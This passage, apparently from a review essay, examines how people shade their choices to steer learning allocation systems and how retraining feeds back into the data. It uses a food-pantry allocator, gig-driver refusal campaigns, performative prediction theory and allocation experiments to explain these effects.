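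Fast retraining cancels an exaggeration only if the allocator can compare it with the truth. The allocator can check client numbers this way, but not the director's views on size. If she distorts those views, faster retraining only brings the distortion into the rule sooner. Zrnic and colleagues also treat people as a population with one joint strategy. A single pantry among hundreds does not lead as such a population can, because the allocator barely responds to it.

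### What the remedies give up

A designer can learn the rule once and promise never to retrain it. People then have no reason to refuse food or hide how well they manage in order to change the rule. But the answers used to learn the rule now affect every later allocation, so the full multiplier applies to that first round. The rule also becomes outdated as pantries open, close and move. And the promise is hard to believe, because the operator will keep collecting records that show where the food could do more good.

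Delaying updates weakens the incentive without removing it. If a choice first affects the rule k rounds later, the multiplier becomes δᵏ/(1 − δ):

| Rounds before a choice takes effect | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 99 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 90 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 82 |

A delay of twenty rounds almost removes the extra incentive for an impatient person but hardly reduces it for a patient one. Meanwhile, everyone is subject to a rule based on old information.

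Amin and colleagues instead have the seller work in batches, dividing time into phases that are each twice as long as the one before. The seller starts each phase by trying every price a fixed number of times, then charges the most profitable one for the rest of the phase. The buyer has no reason to lie in this second part, since her decisions there never affect a later price. To lie in the first part, she has to turn down good offers, and she loses more by doing so when there are more test rounds. The seller also loses revenue during the tests, when it knowingly charges prices that are too high or too low. With ten prices and one of their possible settings, tests take up 31% of a phase of 1,024 rounds and about 1% of a phase of a million. A food allocator that ran such tests would send some deliveries to places it already believed were wrong.

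The third option is to use a person's data only for other people's allocations. Amin and colleagues note that learning prices is strategyproof if each buyer appears only once and the seller sets each buyer's price from earlier buyers' decisions. An allocator that keeps the same pantries for years could imitate this by dividing them into two groups and training each group's rule on the other group's choices. Each rule is then trained on half the data, none of it from the pantries it serves, and two similar pantries may be treated differently because they are in different groups.

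The two groups would also need separate supplies of food. If they shared one, the director could gain by making choices that train the other group's rule to give small deliveries, leaving more for her own group. Even with separate supplies, she could distort her choices to promote an ideal or help a friend in the other group, and two pantries could agree to favour each other.

### Refusing together

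Groups can take advantage of a system that updates quickly in ways that individuals cannot. Zrnic and colleagues describe Uber drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logged back on.

In 2019, two drivers for the American food delivery company DoorDash started a similar campaign, #DeclineNow. They believed that when a driver declined an order, the platform offered it to another driver for slightly more, perhaps 25 cents, so they asked drivers to refuse any order paying less than $7. Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* reported that the drivers' Facebook group had more than 26,000 members, who said their average pay per order had risen significantly, but this was the drivers' own account and had no comparison group.

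Some of these refusals are honest. Nearly a third of orders lost drivers money after basic expenses, according to a survey by the campaign group Working Washington cited in *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024). But a driver who would accept $5 and refuses it to push up the pay is shading.

Sigg and colleagues model the campaign as a series of orders that start at $4. The platform offers each order to a randomly chosen idle driver and adds 25 cents after every refusal. Members of the campaign refuse anything below $7, and everyone else accepts any offer. An order needs 12 refusals to reach $7, so a member gets it only if 13 offers in a row go to members. The chance of this is 1 in 8,192 if half of the idle drivers are members, and about 25% if 90% are. In the 90% case, non-members get the remaining orders and earn an average of $5.14 on each without refusing anything.

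The average driver always gains from the campaign in this model, but the members may not. Their position depends on how many drivers are competing for work:

- **With too few drivers,** joining pays. At $3.60 in expenses per order and two orders an hour, members make $6.80 an hour, compared with $0.80 for non-members.
- **With too many drivers,** non-members benefit from the members' refusals. Joining still pays if the surplus of drivers is small and most of them join, but beyond that point members do worse than non-members.

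The first result relies on a questionable assumption. When drivers are scarce in the model, only one is idle at a time, and the platform keeps offering her the same order at a rising price until she accepts. She would gain less if it made her wait or withdrew the order. Sigg and colleagues suggest that members work in shifts to reduce the surplus of drivers. A researcher interviewed in Marketplace's *What if gig workers could train the algorithms that determine their pay?* thought small areas may also help, presumably because fewer people have to agree. Contact between workers helps too. In an experiment with a real work task, Cardella and Depew found that the ratchet effect came back when workers could communicate.

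The platform in this model follows a fixed rule and does not learn from refusals. Each refusal raises the pay for a single order, and another driver usually receives the increase. If the platform learned its opening offers from what drivers accept, a refusal could also raise later offers, including those to the driver who refused. Sigg and colleagues cite Hardt and co-authors (2023), who concluded that even small groups can have considerable power over a platform that relies on a predictive model. Retraining can therefore make collective shading more rewarding for participants, although drivers who don't take part still share the benefit.

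### When steering corrects the learner

People may also steer a system to correct its wrong inferences about what they want. Someone who wants calm music while she works may love a singer whose songs distract her. If a streaming service learns from how long she listens, it will play that singer more often. She can correct this by skipping the singer's songs, even when she would enjoy them at the time.

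Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead she has to look for this to be worthwhile. In the model, the user decides deliberately whether to start on each item, but impulse determines how long she stays. The system wants to keep her as long as possible. Let r(a) be the value she places, on reflection, on the tempting item and r(b) the value of the better one. When other users' behaviour makes the tempting item the default, refusing it is worthwhile only if

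1/(1 − δ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

The left-hand side is her effective horizon. If the better item is worth 1 and the tempting one 0.8, she has to look more than five interactions ahead. If the tempting one is worth 0.95, that rises to more than 20, because each refusal gives up about as much as before and gains her much less.

The discount multiplier gives the same condition. By refusing once, she gives up r(a) now and gains r(b) − r(a) in each later round, so she benefits when (r(b) − r(a)) × δ/(1 − δ) > r(a). At δ = 0.9, r(b) = 1 and r(a) = 0.8, she gives up 0.8 to gain 9 × 0.2 = 1.8.

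A user who doesn't look far enough ahead accepts the tempting item every time, and the system never learns what she would have preferred. A button for showing disinterest can reduce how far ahead she needs to look. If pressing it lowers her utility by 0.1 and the tempting item holds her attention for twice as long as the better one, she needs to look 3.5 interactions ahead instead of 5. These results come from a model in which users know what each item is worth to them and the system has access to their strategies, and Shirali did not test them on people.

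An allocator can misread people in the same way. Frozen pizza may leave the pantry's shelves faster than vegetables, even though the director thinks vegetables do her clients more good. An allocator that learns from how quickly food is taken will send more pizza. If the director refuses a load of pizza to change that, she gives up food now to influence later deliveries, just as she would if she were misreporting for gain. But in this case her refusal makes the rule more accurate.

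Measures that discourage shading can also discourage this kind of correction. Suppose pizza is worth 0.8 to her and vegetables 1, δ is 0.9, and the designer delays updates by 20 rounds. She still loses 0.8 by refusing the pizza, but the later benefit falls from 1.8 to about 0.24, so she accepts it and the allocator keeps sending it.

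## When allocations change the choices the allocator learns from

The pantry director who refuses a load of pizza is trying to influence later deliveries. But an allocator can change the choices it learns from even if everyone answers honestly and nobody thinks about retraining. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road becomes congested. The app's directions therefore partly determine its next batch of traffic data.

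Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, point out that the effect often shows up as distribution shift, meaning that new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The people who run such a system may not recognise the cause of the shift. If the director asks for more fresh produce this year than last, either a change in her clients or the effect of last year's deliveries on her could explain it.

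### How deliveries change the data

People can only choose from what is on offer. If 80% of the loads offered to a pantry are bread, about 80% of the loads it accepts may be bread too, whatever the director prefers. An allocator that counts accepted loads will infer that she wants bread. One that compares each accepted load with the alternatives she turned down, as the Bradley–Terry model does, avoids this mistake, but it still can't learn whether she wants fish if she is never offered any.

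People also adapt to what they receive, as the director did when she bought a cold store. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls this an individual feedback loop, in which a decision changes a person's characteristics and the system then trains on the changed characteristics.

People may also come to see an allocation as fair because they are used to it. Volunteers who have seen small organisations come first for three years may start to think that they should. This is plausible but hard to document, because researchers would have to ask the same people about fairness before and after the rule came in, and rule out other reasons for any change in their views.

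Some people leave when an allocation doesn't suit them, which changes the data the allocator learns from. Suppose 20 pantries want 30% of the food budget to go on fresh produce and another 20 want 70%, so the average is 50%. The allocator starts at 60%, and any pantry that wants a share more than 25 points away from that drops out. The first 20 leave, and the retrained rule moves to 70%. It now matches what every remaining pantry wants, although nobody has changed their mind. Fybish and Susnjak note that in extreme cases such a loop can remove a whole group from the training data.

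The allocator also sees results only where it sent something. Say two pantries each use 80% of the food they get in a normal week, but one has a broken freezer when its first delivery arrives and uses only 50%. If the allocator then always picks the pantry with the better record, the unlucky one gets no further deliveries, so its record stays at 50%. Lenders have the same problem because they see repayment only on the loans they approved.

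Random deliveries would correct the record. If the allocator chose between the two pantries by coin toss for one load in 20, the less favored pantry would get about one load in 40 this way. Even if that pantry used only 50% of its food, it would waste only about 1.25% of the total through these tests.

These effects can reinforce a rule or work against it. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital forecast that a patient will die, which can lead doctors to withdraw treatment and so make the forecast come true. In their contrasting example, predicting that a patient will soon be readmitted can prompt follow-up care that prevents the readmission. In the food example, steady deliveries of produce lead pantries to buy cold storage and want more, while a glut fills their freezers and makes them want less.

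### Retraining as a repeated calculation

The standard model of this loop, from a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, leaves out people's motives. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that it assumes a smooth response to the rule, whereas models of strategic behaviour start from people's utility functions. The model therefore covers both a director who is steering the allocator and one who has simply bought a cold store.

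Let θ be the rule in force and D(θ) the distribution of answers people give while they live under it. The penalty for applying a rule θ′ to someone whose answer is z is ℓ(z; θ′). Retraining picks

θ_next = the θ′ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The allocator learns a new rule from answers people gave under the old one, and the new rule then changes their answers again. A rule is performatively stable if learning from the answers people give under it produces the same rule.

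Suppose θ is the share of the food budget spent on fresh produce, and the penalty is the squared distance between θ and the share a person wants. Retraining then sets θ to the average share people want. If that average is 0.3 + εθ, ε measures how strongly people respond to the current share. The table starts from a share of 0.2. In its second row, people want less produce as its share rises, for example because their freezers are full.

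| Average wish when the share is θ | After 1 retraining | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 0.5θ | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 − 0.5θ | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.575 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 + 1.1θ | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first two rows, each retraining halves the distance to 0.60. In the third, each increase in the share raises the average wish by a larger amount, so the share climbs to the cap of 1.

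Perdomo and co-authors prove a general version of this result. It depends on three quantities:

- **Sensitivity, ε.** When the rule changes by one unit, the distribution of answers moves by at most ε. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which one would have to shift the individual answers to turn one distribution into the other.
- **Strong convexity, γ.** This is the least curvature the penalty has as the rule varies. A large γ means the penalty rises steeply on both sides of the best fit, so small changes in the data cannot move that fit far.
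- **Smoothness, β.** This is the most that the slope of the penalty can change when an answer changes by one unit.

If two rules are each retrained once, the distance between them becomes at most εβ/γ times what it was. Repeated retraining therefore converges to a single stable rule from any starting point when ε < γ/β. The squared penalty has slope 2(θ − z), so γ and β are both 2 and the condition is ε < 1.

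The condition guarantees that the starting point has no lasting effect, but it doesn't guarantee a moderate result. In the budget example, any ε of 0.7 or more leads to the cap, because 0.3/(1 − ε) is then at least 1. When the condition fails, the starting point can matter. Suppose the average wish is 1.1θ − 0.05 in two cities with identical people. The city that starts with a share of 0.6 reaches 1 after 17 retrainings, and the city that starts at 0.4 reaches 0 after 17, even though both allocators followed what local people asked for.

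### A perfect fit that the allocator helped to produce

At the stable share of 0.60 in the first row, people on average want exactly what they get, so further retraining will not change the rule and a check against their latest answers will find no average error. But the same people wanted 0.40 under the old share of 0.2, and would have wanted 0.30 if nothing had been allocated to fresh produce. The allocator's influence on what people want therefore accounts for a third of the final figure if the baseline is 0.40, or half if it is 0.30.

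The theory does not help choose the baseline. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the standard model compares one deployed rule with another and omits the case where no rule is deployed. It therefore cannot define the effect of introducing an allocator.

Nor can the latest answers reveal how much the allocator contributed, since people who had wanted 0.60 all along would give the same ones. Older records are more useful. When the share went from 0.2 to 0.4, the average wish went from 0.40 to 0.50, which suggests an ε of 0.5. The designer could have predicted the final 0.60 from these two rounds, provided that nothing else had changed people's wishes in the meantime. An allocator that overwrites its old training data loses this evidence. (Whether it should aim for 0.40 or 0.60 is a separate question about which preferences ought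 to count.)

The basic model also assumes, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, that people react to each rule as if it were the first one ever deployed. But habits take time to change. Suppose that in each round people move only halfway from their previous wish to the one the current share would eventually produce. The share then goes from 0.2 to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.49 instead of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.55. It is still heading for 0.60, but a designer who sees a change of only 0.04 in the last round might conclude that the rule has settled.

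### Stable rules and best rules

A stable rule fits the answers it produces better than any other rule would. A performatively optimal rule has the lowest average penalty when each rule is judged on the answers it would produce. The two can differ. With Frankel and Kartik's inflated need reports, the optimal weight was slightly below the stable one.

They can differ without any exaggeration. Keep the average wish at 0.3 + 0.5θ, but suppose people disagree more as the fresh share grows, with a variance of 0.05θ. The average penalty is then

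(0.3 − 0.5θ)² + 0.05θ

At the stable share of 0.60, the penalty is 0.0300. It reaches its minimum of 0.0275 at a share of 0.50, even though people living under that share want 0.55 on average, because they disagree less with one another. That share is optimal only in minimizing the penalty, which doesn't mean the rule is better for anyone. A designer who pursues the minimum penalty may end up choosing the people who are easiest to fit.

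Perdomo and co-authors limit how far apart the two kinds of rule can be. If L is the most that the penalty can change when an answer changes by one unit, the distance between a stable rule and an optimal one is at most

2Lε/γ

With a squared penalty and all shares between 0 and 1, L and γ are both 2, so the bound is 2ε. At ε = 0.05, the two rules lie within 0.1 of each other. At ε = 0.5, the bound is 1, which is the whole range, so the designer learns nothing from it.

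Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a designer can confirm that a rule is stable by retraining on the data it produces, but can confirm that it is optimal only by comparing it with every other rule on the data each would produce. Ordinary retraining therefore tends to find stable rules, which are optimal only by luck or with extra information.

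### When behaviour jumps

All of this assumes that a small change in the rule has a small effect on people. This assumption fails when the allocator turns a prediction into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a neighbourhood gets extra food if its predicted shortage is 50 or more, and its shortage is 40 with the extra food and 60 without it. Then no single prediction is stable. If the allocator predicts 60, the neighbourhood gets the food and its shortage falls to 40. Retraining on that result lowers the prediction to 40, so the food stops and the shortage returns to 60.

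Randomising avoids this problem. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) allows the learner to draw its rule at random from a mixture of several. A mixture is stable if no single fixed rule would have fitted the resulting data better. In the example, the allocator could predict 50 half the time and 49.9 the other half. The data would then be an even mix of 40s and 60s, and no fixed prediction fits those noticeably better than 50.

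This is a weak success, because every one of those predictions is wrong by about 10. The neighbourhood also gets food in half the periods, depending on which of two nearly identical predictions the allocator draws. Stability means that refitting offers no easy improvement, but the predictions can still be inaccurate and the allocation can still make little sense.

Farina and Perdomo are mainly concerned with how many rules a designer has to try on real people. Their earlier work showed that a stable mixture can always be found for convex penalties, however people respond, but the number of deployments grew as a power of 1/a, where a is the permitted shortfall in fit. Their new method needs about d·log(1/a) deployments for a rule with d weights, ignoring constants and smaller factors. With seven weights, dividing a by ten adds about 16 deployments, or more than a year of monthly updates. Farina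 and Perdomo also prove that, for high accuracy, no method can do much better in the worst case.

With only one weight, the method amounts to repeated halving. Say the average wish is 0.06 + 0.9θ, so the stable share is again 0.60:

1. Deploy a share of 0.5. People want 0.51, which is more than they get, so discard every share below 0.5.
2. Deploy 0.75. People want 0.735, which is less than they get, so discard every share above 0.75.
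3. Continue with the midpoint of whatever range is left.

After six deployments, the remaining range is 0.594 to 0.609. Ordinary retraining starting from 0.2 would take 36 rounds to come within 0.01 of the answer, because each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap.

The drawback is that the method needs a lot of data. At the fifth deployment, the allocator has to establish that people want 0.5944 when they get 0.5938. If individual wishes have a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting this difference reliably takes about 400,000 answers. Farina and Perdomo have in mind platforms that collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. A food charity with 23 participants has too little data and too few chances to release a new model.

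They also show that randomising is unnecessary when εβ/γ is at most 1, because the designer can average the rules in the mixture that their method finds, and the average is itself a stable rule. Earlier guarantees for ordinary retraining did not cover the case of exactly 1. When responses are strong enough to push the ratio above 1, finding a single stable rule can be PPAD-hard, meaning that computer scientists don't expect any efficient method to work in every case.

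### How much the data can reveal

Feedback also makes an allocator's estimates less certain than they look. Each retraining uses a limited number of answers, so the new share is slightly off. People then respond to that share, and the next estimate includes part of the error. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) work out how these errors build up across rounds.

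In the budget example, the variance of the error after many rounds is 1/(1 − ε²) times the variance from one round's sampling. A standard 95% confidence interval around the latest share would contain the stable share about 91% of the time at ε = 0.5, but only about 61% at ε = 0.9. More retraining doesn't help, because every round adds new sampling error.

Gao and colleagues found substantial shortfalls of this kind in simulations, including one built on data from an educational intervention and one in which a system learns which language model should answer each question. Their correction requires an estimate of how people respond to the rule, which they get by deliberately varying the policy slightly. An allocator could do this by giving some districts a share of 0.58 and others 0.62, though this would mean treating districts slightly differently for the sake of the estimate.

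Pilot projects add a further difficulty because the people in them may respond differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses the worst case, in which the people in the training sample make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them fail. For example, ten pilot pantries might buy cold stores and come to want exactly the produce the allocator sends. The rule would then look excellent on their data, but pantries elsewhere, with no room for cold stores, might turn the produce away.

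Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how badly a model trained on a sample can perform on the wider population. The limits depend on the fraction of people in the sample whose behaviour the predictions changed. The researchers apply them to German employment records from 1975 to 2017, in a setting where job centres give training places to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. The more people the centres send on training, the weaker the guarantee about the model's performance beyond the sample. Data from an allocator that changes more people's behaviour are therefore less reliable evidence about people it has not yet reached.

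The guarantee is an upper limit on the error, and the actual error may be far smaller. It also assumes that behaviour responds continuously to the rule. But Rodemann and colleagues found that retraining on the altered sample can sometimes improve the guarantee, so a designer need not discard such data.

### The same people under different rules

Experiments with money show how strongly an allocation rule can affect what people give. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), groups of four played an investment game. Each round, one player received 10 coins, and the other three received the same amount as each other, between 2 and 10. Players then decided how many of their coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among them.

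The first experiment, with 756 people, compared three rules. The table shows what each rule would pay if the richer player had 10 coins, the others had 2, and everyone contributed all their coins. The last column describes what people did over ten rounds.

| How the rule divides the fund | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets | Contributions over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 6.4 | 6.4 | Fell |
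| By coins contributed | 16.0 | 3.2 | Rose |
| By fraction of own coins contributed | 6.4 | 6.4 | Rose among poorer players, stayed flat for the richer one |

The incentives explain much of this. Under equal division, a player who puts a coin into the fund gets only 0.4 coins back. Under the third rule, if the others give everything, the richer player ends the round with 6.4 coins by also giving everything and with 10 by giving nothing.

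Players were responding to the current rule and had no future training to influence. But an allocator that treated contributions as a fixed trait would learn from contributions under the first rule that people are reluctant to share, and from those under the second that they are keen to. The rules always came in the same order in this experiment, which could have affected the comparison, but Koster and colleagues found almost the same pattern in a second experiment with 2,508 people, where the order varied.

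They then built an allocator that took these responses into account. They trained neural networks on about 4,000 pilot records to imitate human players, then used reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, to find the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. Real players played ten rounds under this rule and ten under one of the three standard rules, then voted on which to play again. A rule's chance of being used was its share of the four votes, as under random dictatorship, so nobody could gain by voting against their preference.

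The learned rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal division, 60.8% against division by coins and 54.5% against division by fraction. It mostly divided by fraction too, but returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins. In the most unequal groups, where the poorer players had 2 or 4 coins each, it had no clear lead over division by fraction, with 47.4% of the votes.

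An allocator can fail when its designer assumes how people will respond instead of measuring it. Koster and colleagues trained a second allocator on simulated players who only maximised their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, it paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. In games with real people, the richer player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group ended up with less. Of 736 people who tried both allocators, 57.2% preferred the one trained on human behaviour.

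### A shared pool that could run out

Each round of the 2022 game started afresh. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which choices in one round limit how much can be allocated in the next. An allocator hands out units from a pool of 200 to four players, who keep some and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool cannot exceed 200, and the game ends if it runs out. In the first experiment, 160 groups played for up to 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each of four allocation rules.

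| Rule | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Players still receiving units at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | All four |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | All four |
| Proportional to what each player last returned | 60% | Never all four |
| Learned by reinforcement learning | 65% | All four in more than half of these games |

The learned rule was designed to maximise the players' total earnings. Players earned about 150% more under it than under the proportional rule, which produced the highest total earnings of the other three rules. Their earnings were also more evenly spread, with a Gini index of just over 20 compared with just under 40.

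The proportional rule is a clear case of selective observation. A player who returns nothing receives nothing in the next round, so she has nothing to return in that round or any later one. Her record from then on is all zeros. A learner that didn't account for what she had received would treat these zeros as persistent selfishness. Some of these players may not have chosen to return nothing, because players could return only whole units. Anyone who received less than one unit had to keep it all, and the proportional rule then gave them nothing in every later round.

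The learned rule also excluded players who returned little, but typically for only one to five rounds. It then made them a generous offer, so it kept getting new evidence about them. Its offers were more closely related to what players returned in the same round than to what they had returned before. Koster and colleagues take this to mean that the offers encouraged players to return more.

The simulated players serve as an estimate of D(θ), so the allocator can search for the rule with the best results once people have responded, whereas ordinary retraining would stop at any stable rule. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) notes that results from simulated economies in general depend on how plausible the model is and how well it fits the data. In the 2025 experiments the fit was close, and the simulation correctly predicted how real players would do under a rule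 the simulated players had not been trained on.

Koster and colleagues also went through the feedback loop once, training new simulated players on data that included 453 further groups, some of which had played under the first learned rule. They then used these simulated players to train a second allocator. Human players earned more under it than under a simple written rule that gave equal shares only when the pool was nearly full (p < 0.05), but their earnings were less equal. They preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand, so comparing the two on total earnings alone would have favored the one they liked less.

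In the last experiment, groups played three games in a row. Their earnings rose from the first game to the third under the second allocator (p = 0.005) and fell under the proportional rule (p = 0.016). People behaved differently under the same rule as they gained experience with it, which the basic model cannot represent because it has no memory. One retraining is too few to show whether repeated retraining would lead to a stable rule. Contributions in a game also record only what people did under each rule, so they cannot show whether people's views of a fair division changed.

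## Telling a shaded choice from a changed preference

The data an allocator retrains on, like the records of the investment games, show that people's choices changed but not why.

Suppose the pantry director chooses between a load of fresh produce and a load of tins ten times a year. She took produce five times last year and seven times this year. At least four things could explain the increase.

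| Cause | What happened this year | What the allocator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Shading | She likes both equally, but twice took produce to steer later deliveries | Keep the old estimate and weaken the incentive |
| Changed preference | She bought a cold store and now prefers produce about 70% of the time | Update the estimate, if her new preference should count |
| Restricted menu | Four times, both loads were produce, and she split the other six choices evenly | Keep the old estimate and offer tins more often |
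| Ordinary inconsistency | She likes both equally and happened to take produce seven times | Collect more answers first |

Someone who likes both equally would take produce at least seven times out of ten in about 17% of years. Sending more produce would be right only if her preference had changed. If she is shading her choices, sending more would reward her for it, and if the menu caused her choices, sending more would narrow the menu further.

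Recording the options people were offered makes it possible to account for differences in the menu, and collecting more answers reduces the effect of inconsistency, but neither distinguishes consistent shading from a real change in preference. Many models remove this problem by assumption. Wojtowicz and colleagues, for instance, give each person one fixed set of weights, which rules out a change in preference.

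### How often people disagree with themselves

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured ordinary inconsistency in people's judgments about kidney allocation. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get a kidney, making 60 choices per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six comparisons, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. The researchers analysed 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

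When almost everyone agreed on which patient should come first, individuals departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time. On the three comparisons that divided people in the larger study, they did so 12% to 14% of the time. The averages and spreads in the paper imply that two answers from the same person to one of these three questions would differ about one time in five. People varied a lot in how often they changed their answers, and only 5 of the 52 never did.

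People took longer over answers that departed from their usual one, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the reversals. Their answers were least stable when the two patients scored about equally under their fitted weights. This makes shading harder to spot, because people also give up least by answering falsely in close calls, and a false answer looks most natural there.

Fitting a model also adds instability. Models trained on different sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, only six percentage points more than models of different people. But when Boerstler and colleagues simulated people who followed one fixed rule, models trained on different sessions agreed on only 89%. Roughly half of the disagreement could therefore come from estimating a rule from 60 answers.

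Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, and analysed responses from 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Average reversal rates ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the comparison. Models from two sessions also disagreed slightly more when the sessions were further apart. These people had received nothing from an allocator and had nothing to gain from their answers, so some drift is normal even over two weeks.

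Ordinary inconsistency should produce about as many switches in one direction as in the other. If a person always has probability p of picking A and her answers are independent, she switches from A to B between two rounds with probability p(1 − p), and from B to A with the same probability. Suppose an allocator repeats 200 comparisons and 40 answers change. If preferences are constant, about 20 should go each way. Inconsistency alone would be very unlikely to produce 32 switches towards small pantries and 8 away from them, so something else must have moved the answers, but it could be either shading or a changed preference.

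### Changing what people stand to gain

A designer can try to tell a shaded choice from a changed preference by changing the incentive while leaving people's experience of the allocator alone. She could tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that their answers will train the rule, and the other half that theirs will not. Both halves have the same preferences and past deliveries on average, so a gap between their answers suggests that people are adapting what they report to the learner.

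*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* reports a music-player experiment with 657 people in the final sample. Half expected personalised recommendations at the end. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs during the test, so differences in the songs could not explain differences in behaviour. People told that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as people told that it relied on listening time.

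People can adapt to a learner without misleading it. Someone who presses "like" more often because the system relies on that button may be reporting her taste more clearly. The direction of a change is more informative than the fact that it happened. If directors of small pantries shift towards favouring small pantries and directors of large ones towards favouring large ones, they are probably shading for gain. If both groups shift the same way, they may be trying to teach the system an ideal. The test can also miss shading by people who steer algorithms out of habit, since they may do so even when nothing depends on their choices.

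The operator runs the test honestly only if it leaves the second half's answers out of the training data, but doing so denies those people a say in a rule they live under. Swapping the halves each round would divide that loss between them.

The designer could also vary how much each answer counts. If someone wants a share of 0.5, the truthful result is 0.7 and B/c is 5, the shading formula predicts that she reports about 0.46 when her answer has 4% of the weight and 0.43 when it has 8%. A line through these two reports gives 0.49 at a weight of zero, close to her real preference. A changed preference would produce the same answer at both weights. However, the Frankfurt dictators chose more selfishly when their data counted for less, so a weaker sense of responsibility at the lower weight could hide the fall in shading. The test also gives some people, chosen by lottery, twice the say of others.

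A third option is to compare survey answers with choices that decide where real food goes. Lying in a survey carries little penalty, so shading should appear mostly there, while a changed preference should appear in both. Say the director favours produce in 70% of survey questions but takes it only half the time when she picks her own pantry's next load. She may be shading, or she may think other pantries need produce more than hers does. To distinguish the two, the real choices have to concern the same recipients as the survey questions, and a false answer has to leave her worse off.

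Real choices are hardest on pantries with little to spare. The test would also miss more of the shading by well-supplied pantries, which can more easily bear the consequences of a false choice. The two kidney studies do not show how people would behave when choices are real, because all the patients in them were fictional. Boerstler and colleagues note that doctors or kidney patients might show more or less instability, or have different reasons for it.

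### Changing what people receive

To measure the effect of the deliveries, the designer needs to compare the pantries that receive them with pantries that don't. If both groups shift towards produce equally, the cause is probably something they share, such as a change in food prices. If only the served pantries shift, either the deliveries changed their preferences or the prospect of more deliveries led them to shade their choices.

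Combining this comparison with the test of what people know about training can distinguish a shaded choice from a changed preference. The figures below are invented. Everyone answers the same comparisons, so menus cannot explain the differences.

| Answers favouring produce | Told their answers train the rule | Told they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Served by the allocator for a year | 70% | 62% |
| Not yet served | 54% | 50% |

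Among people with no reason to shade their answers, a year of deliveries raises the figure by 12 points. Knowing about the training adds 8 points among people already receiving deliveries and 4 among those who are not. To detect the 8-point gap reliably, the designer would need about 550 people in each of the two groups receiving deliveries if each person answered once, far more than took part in the food project.

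Keeping districts out also delays any benefit the allocator would bring them. The designer can limit the delay by bringing districts in one after another, in random order. The comparison becomes less reliable if directors in different districts talk to each other, or if the allocator takes food that the unserved districts would have received.

Inside the served districts, the allocator tends to send produce to pantries that already want it, so comparing those pantries with others would exaggerate the allocator's influence on their answers. Suppose 80% of answers favour produce at the pantries it chose for produce, and 40% do elsewhere. It then allocates some loads by lottery, and later 63% of the winners' answers favour produce, compared with 58% of the losers'. Receiving produce raised the share by only about five points, so most of the original 40-point gap probably reflects earlier differences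 between the pantries.

A lottery also brings back options that the allocator had stopped offering. It loses little welfare when the options are nearly tied. If one pantry would benefit 2% more than another, a coin toss loses about 1% on average. A lottery between pantries with very different needs is much harder to defend, because the allocator knowingly sends some food to pantries that need it less in order to collect data.

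Even a short encounter with an algorithm may affect how people treat others. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* describes experiments in which people who had encountered an unfair algorithm in a dictator game were less willing to punish an unfair person afterwards. But the experiments had no group that encountered a fair or neutral algorithm, so dealing with any algorithm might have had the same effect.

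### Asking again later

In practice, retesting people after the training ends does not conclusively distinguish shaded answers from changed preferences, even though shaded answers should revert once people no longer gain from shading, and changed preferences should last.

The ultimatum experiments by Treiman and colleagues showed that behaviour people adopt while training a machine can outlast the training, possibly out of habit. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* compared 100 people who had help from a biased AI with 99 who had none, partly to see whether the AI's influence would also last. Scientific American reported that the bias could persist in people's behaviour after they stopped using the program.

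A lasting change could come from habit, a new preference, a wish to appear consistent, or doubt that the training has ended. A change that disappears doesn't prove shading either. If the produce deliveries stop and the director sells her cold store, she may sincerely prefer tins again.

Looking at whose answers stay changed helps distinguish a shaded choice from a changed preference. If the change lasts among people who supplied the rule's training data but never received its deliveries, habit is a likely explanation. If it lasts among people who received deliveries but never supplied training data, the deliveries probably changed what they want.

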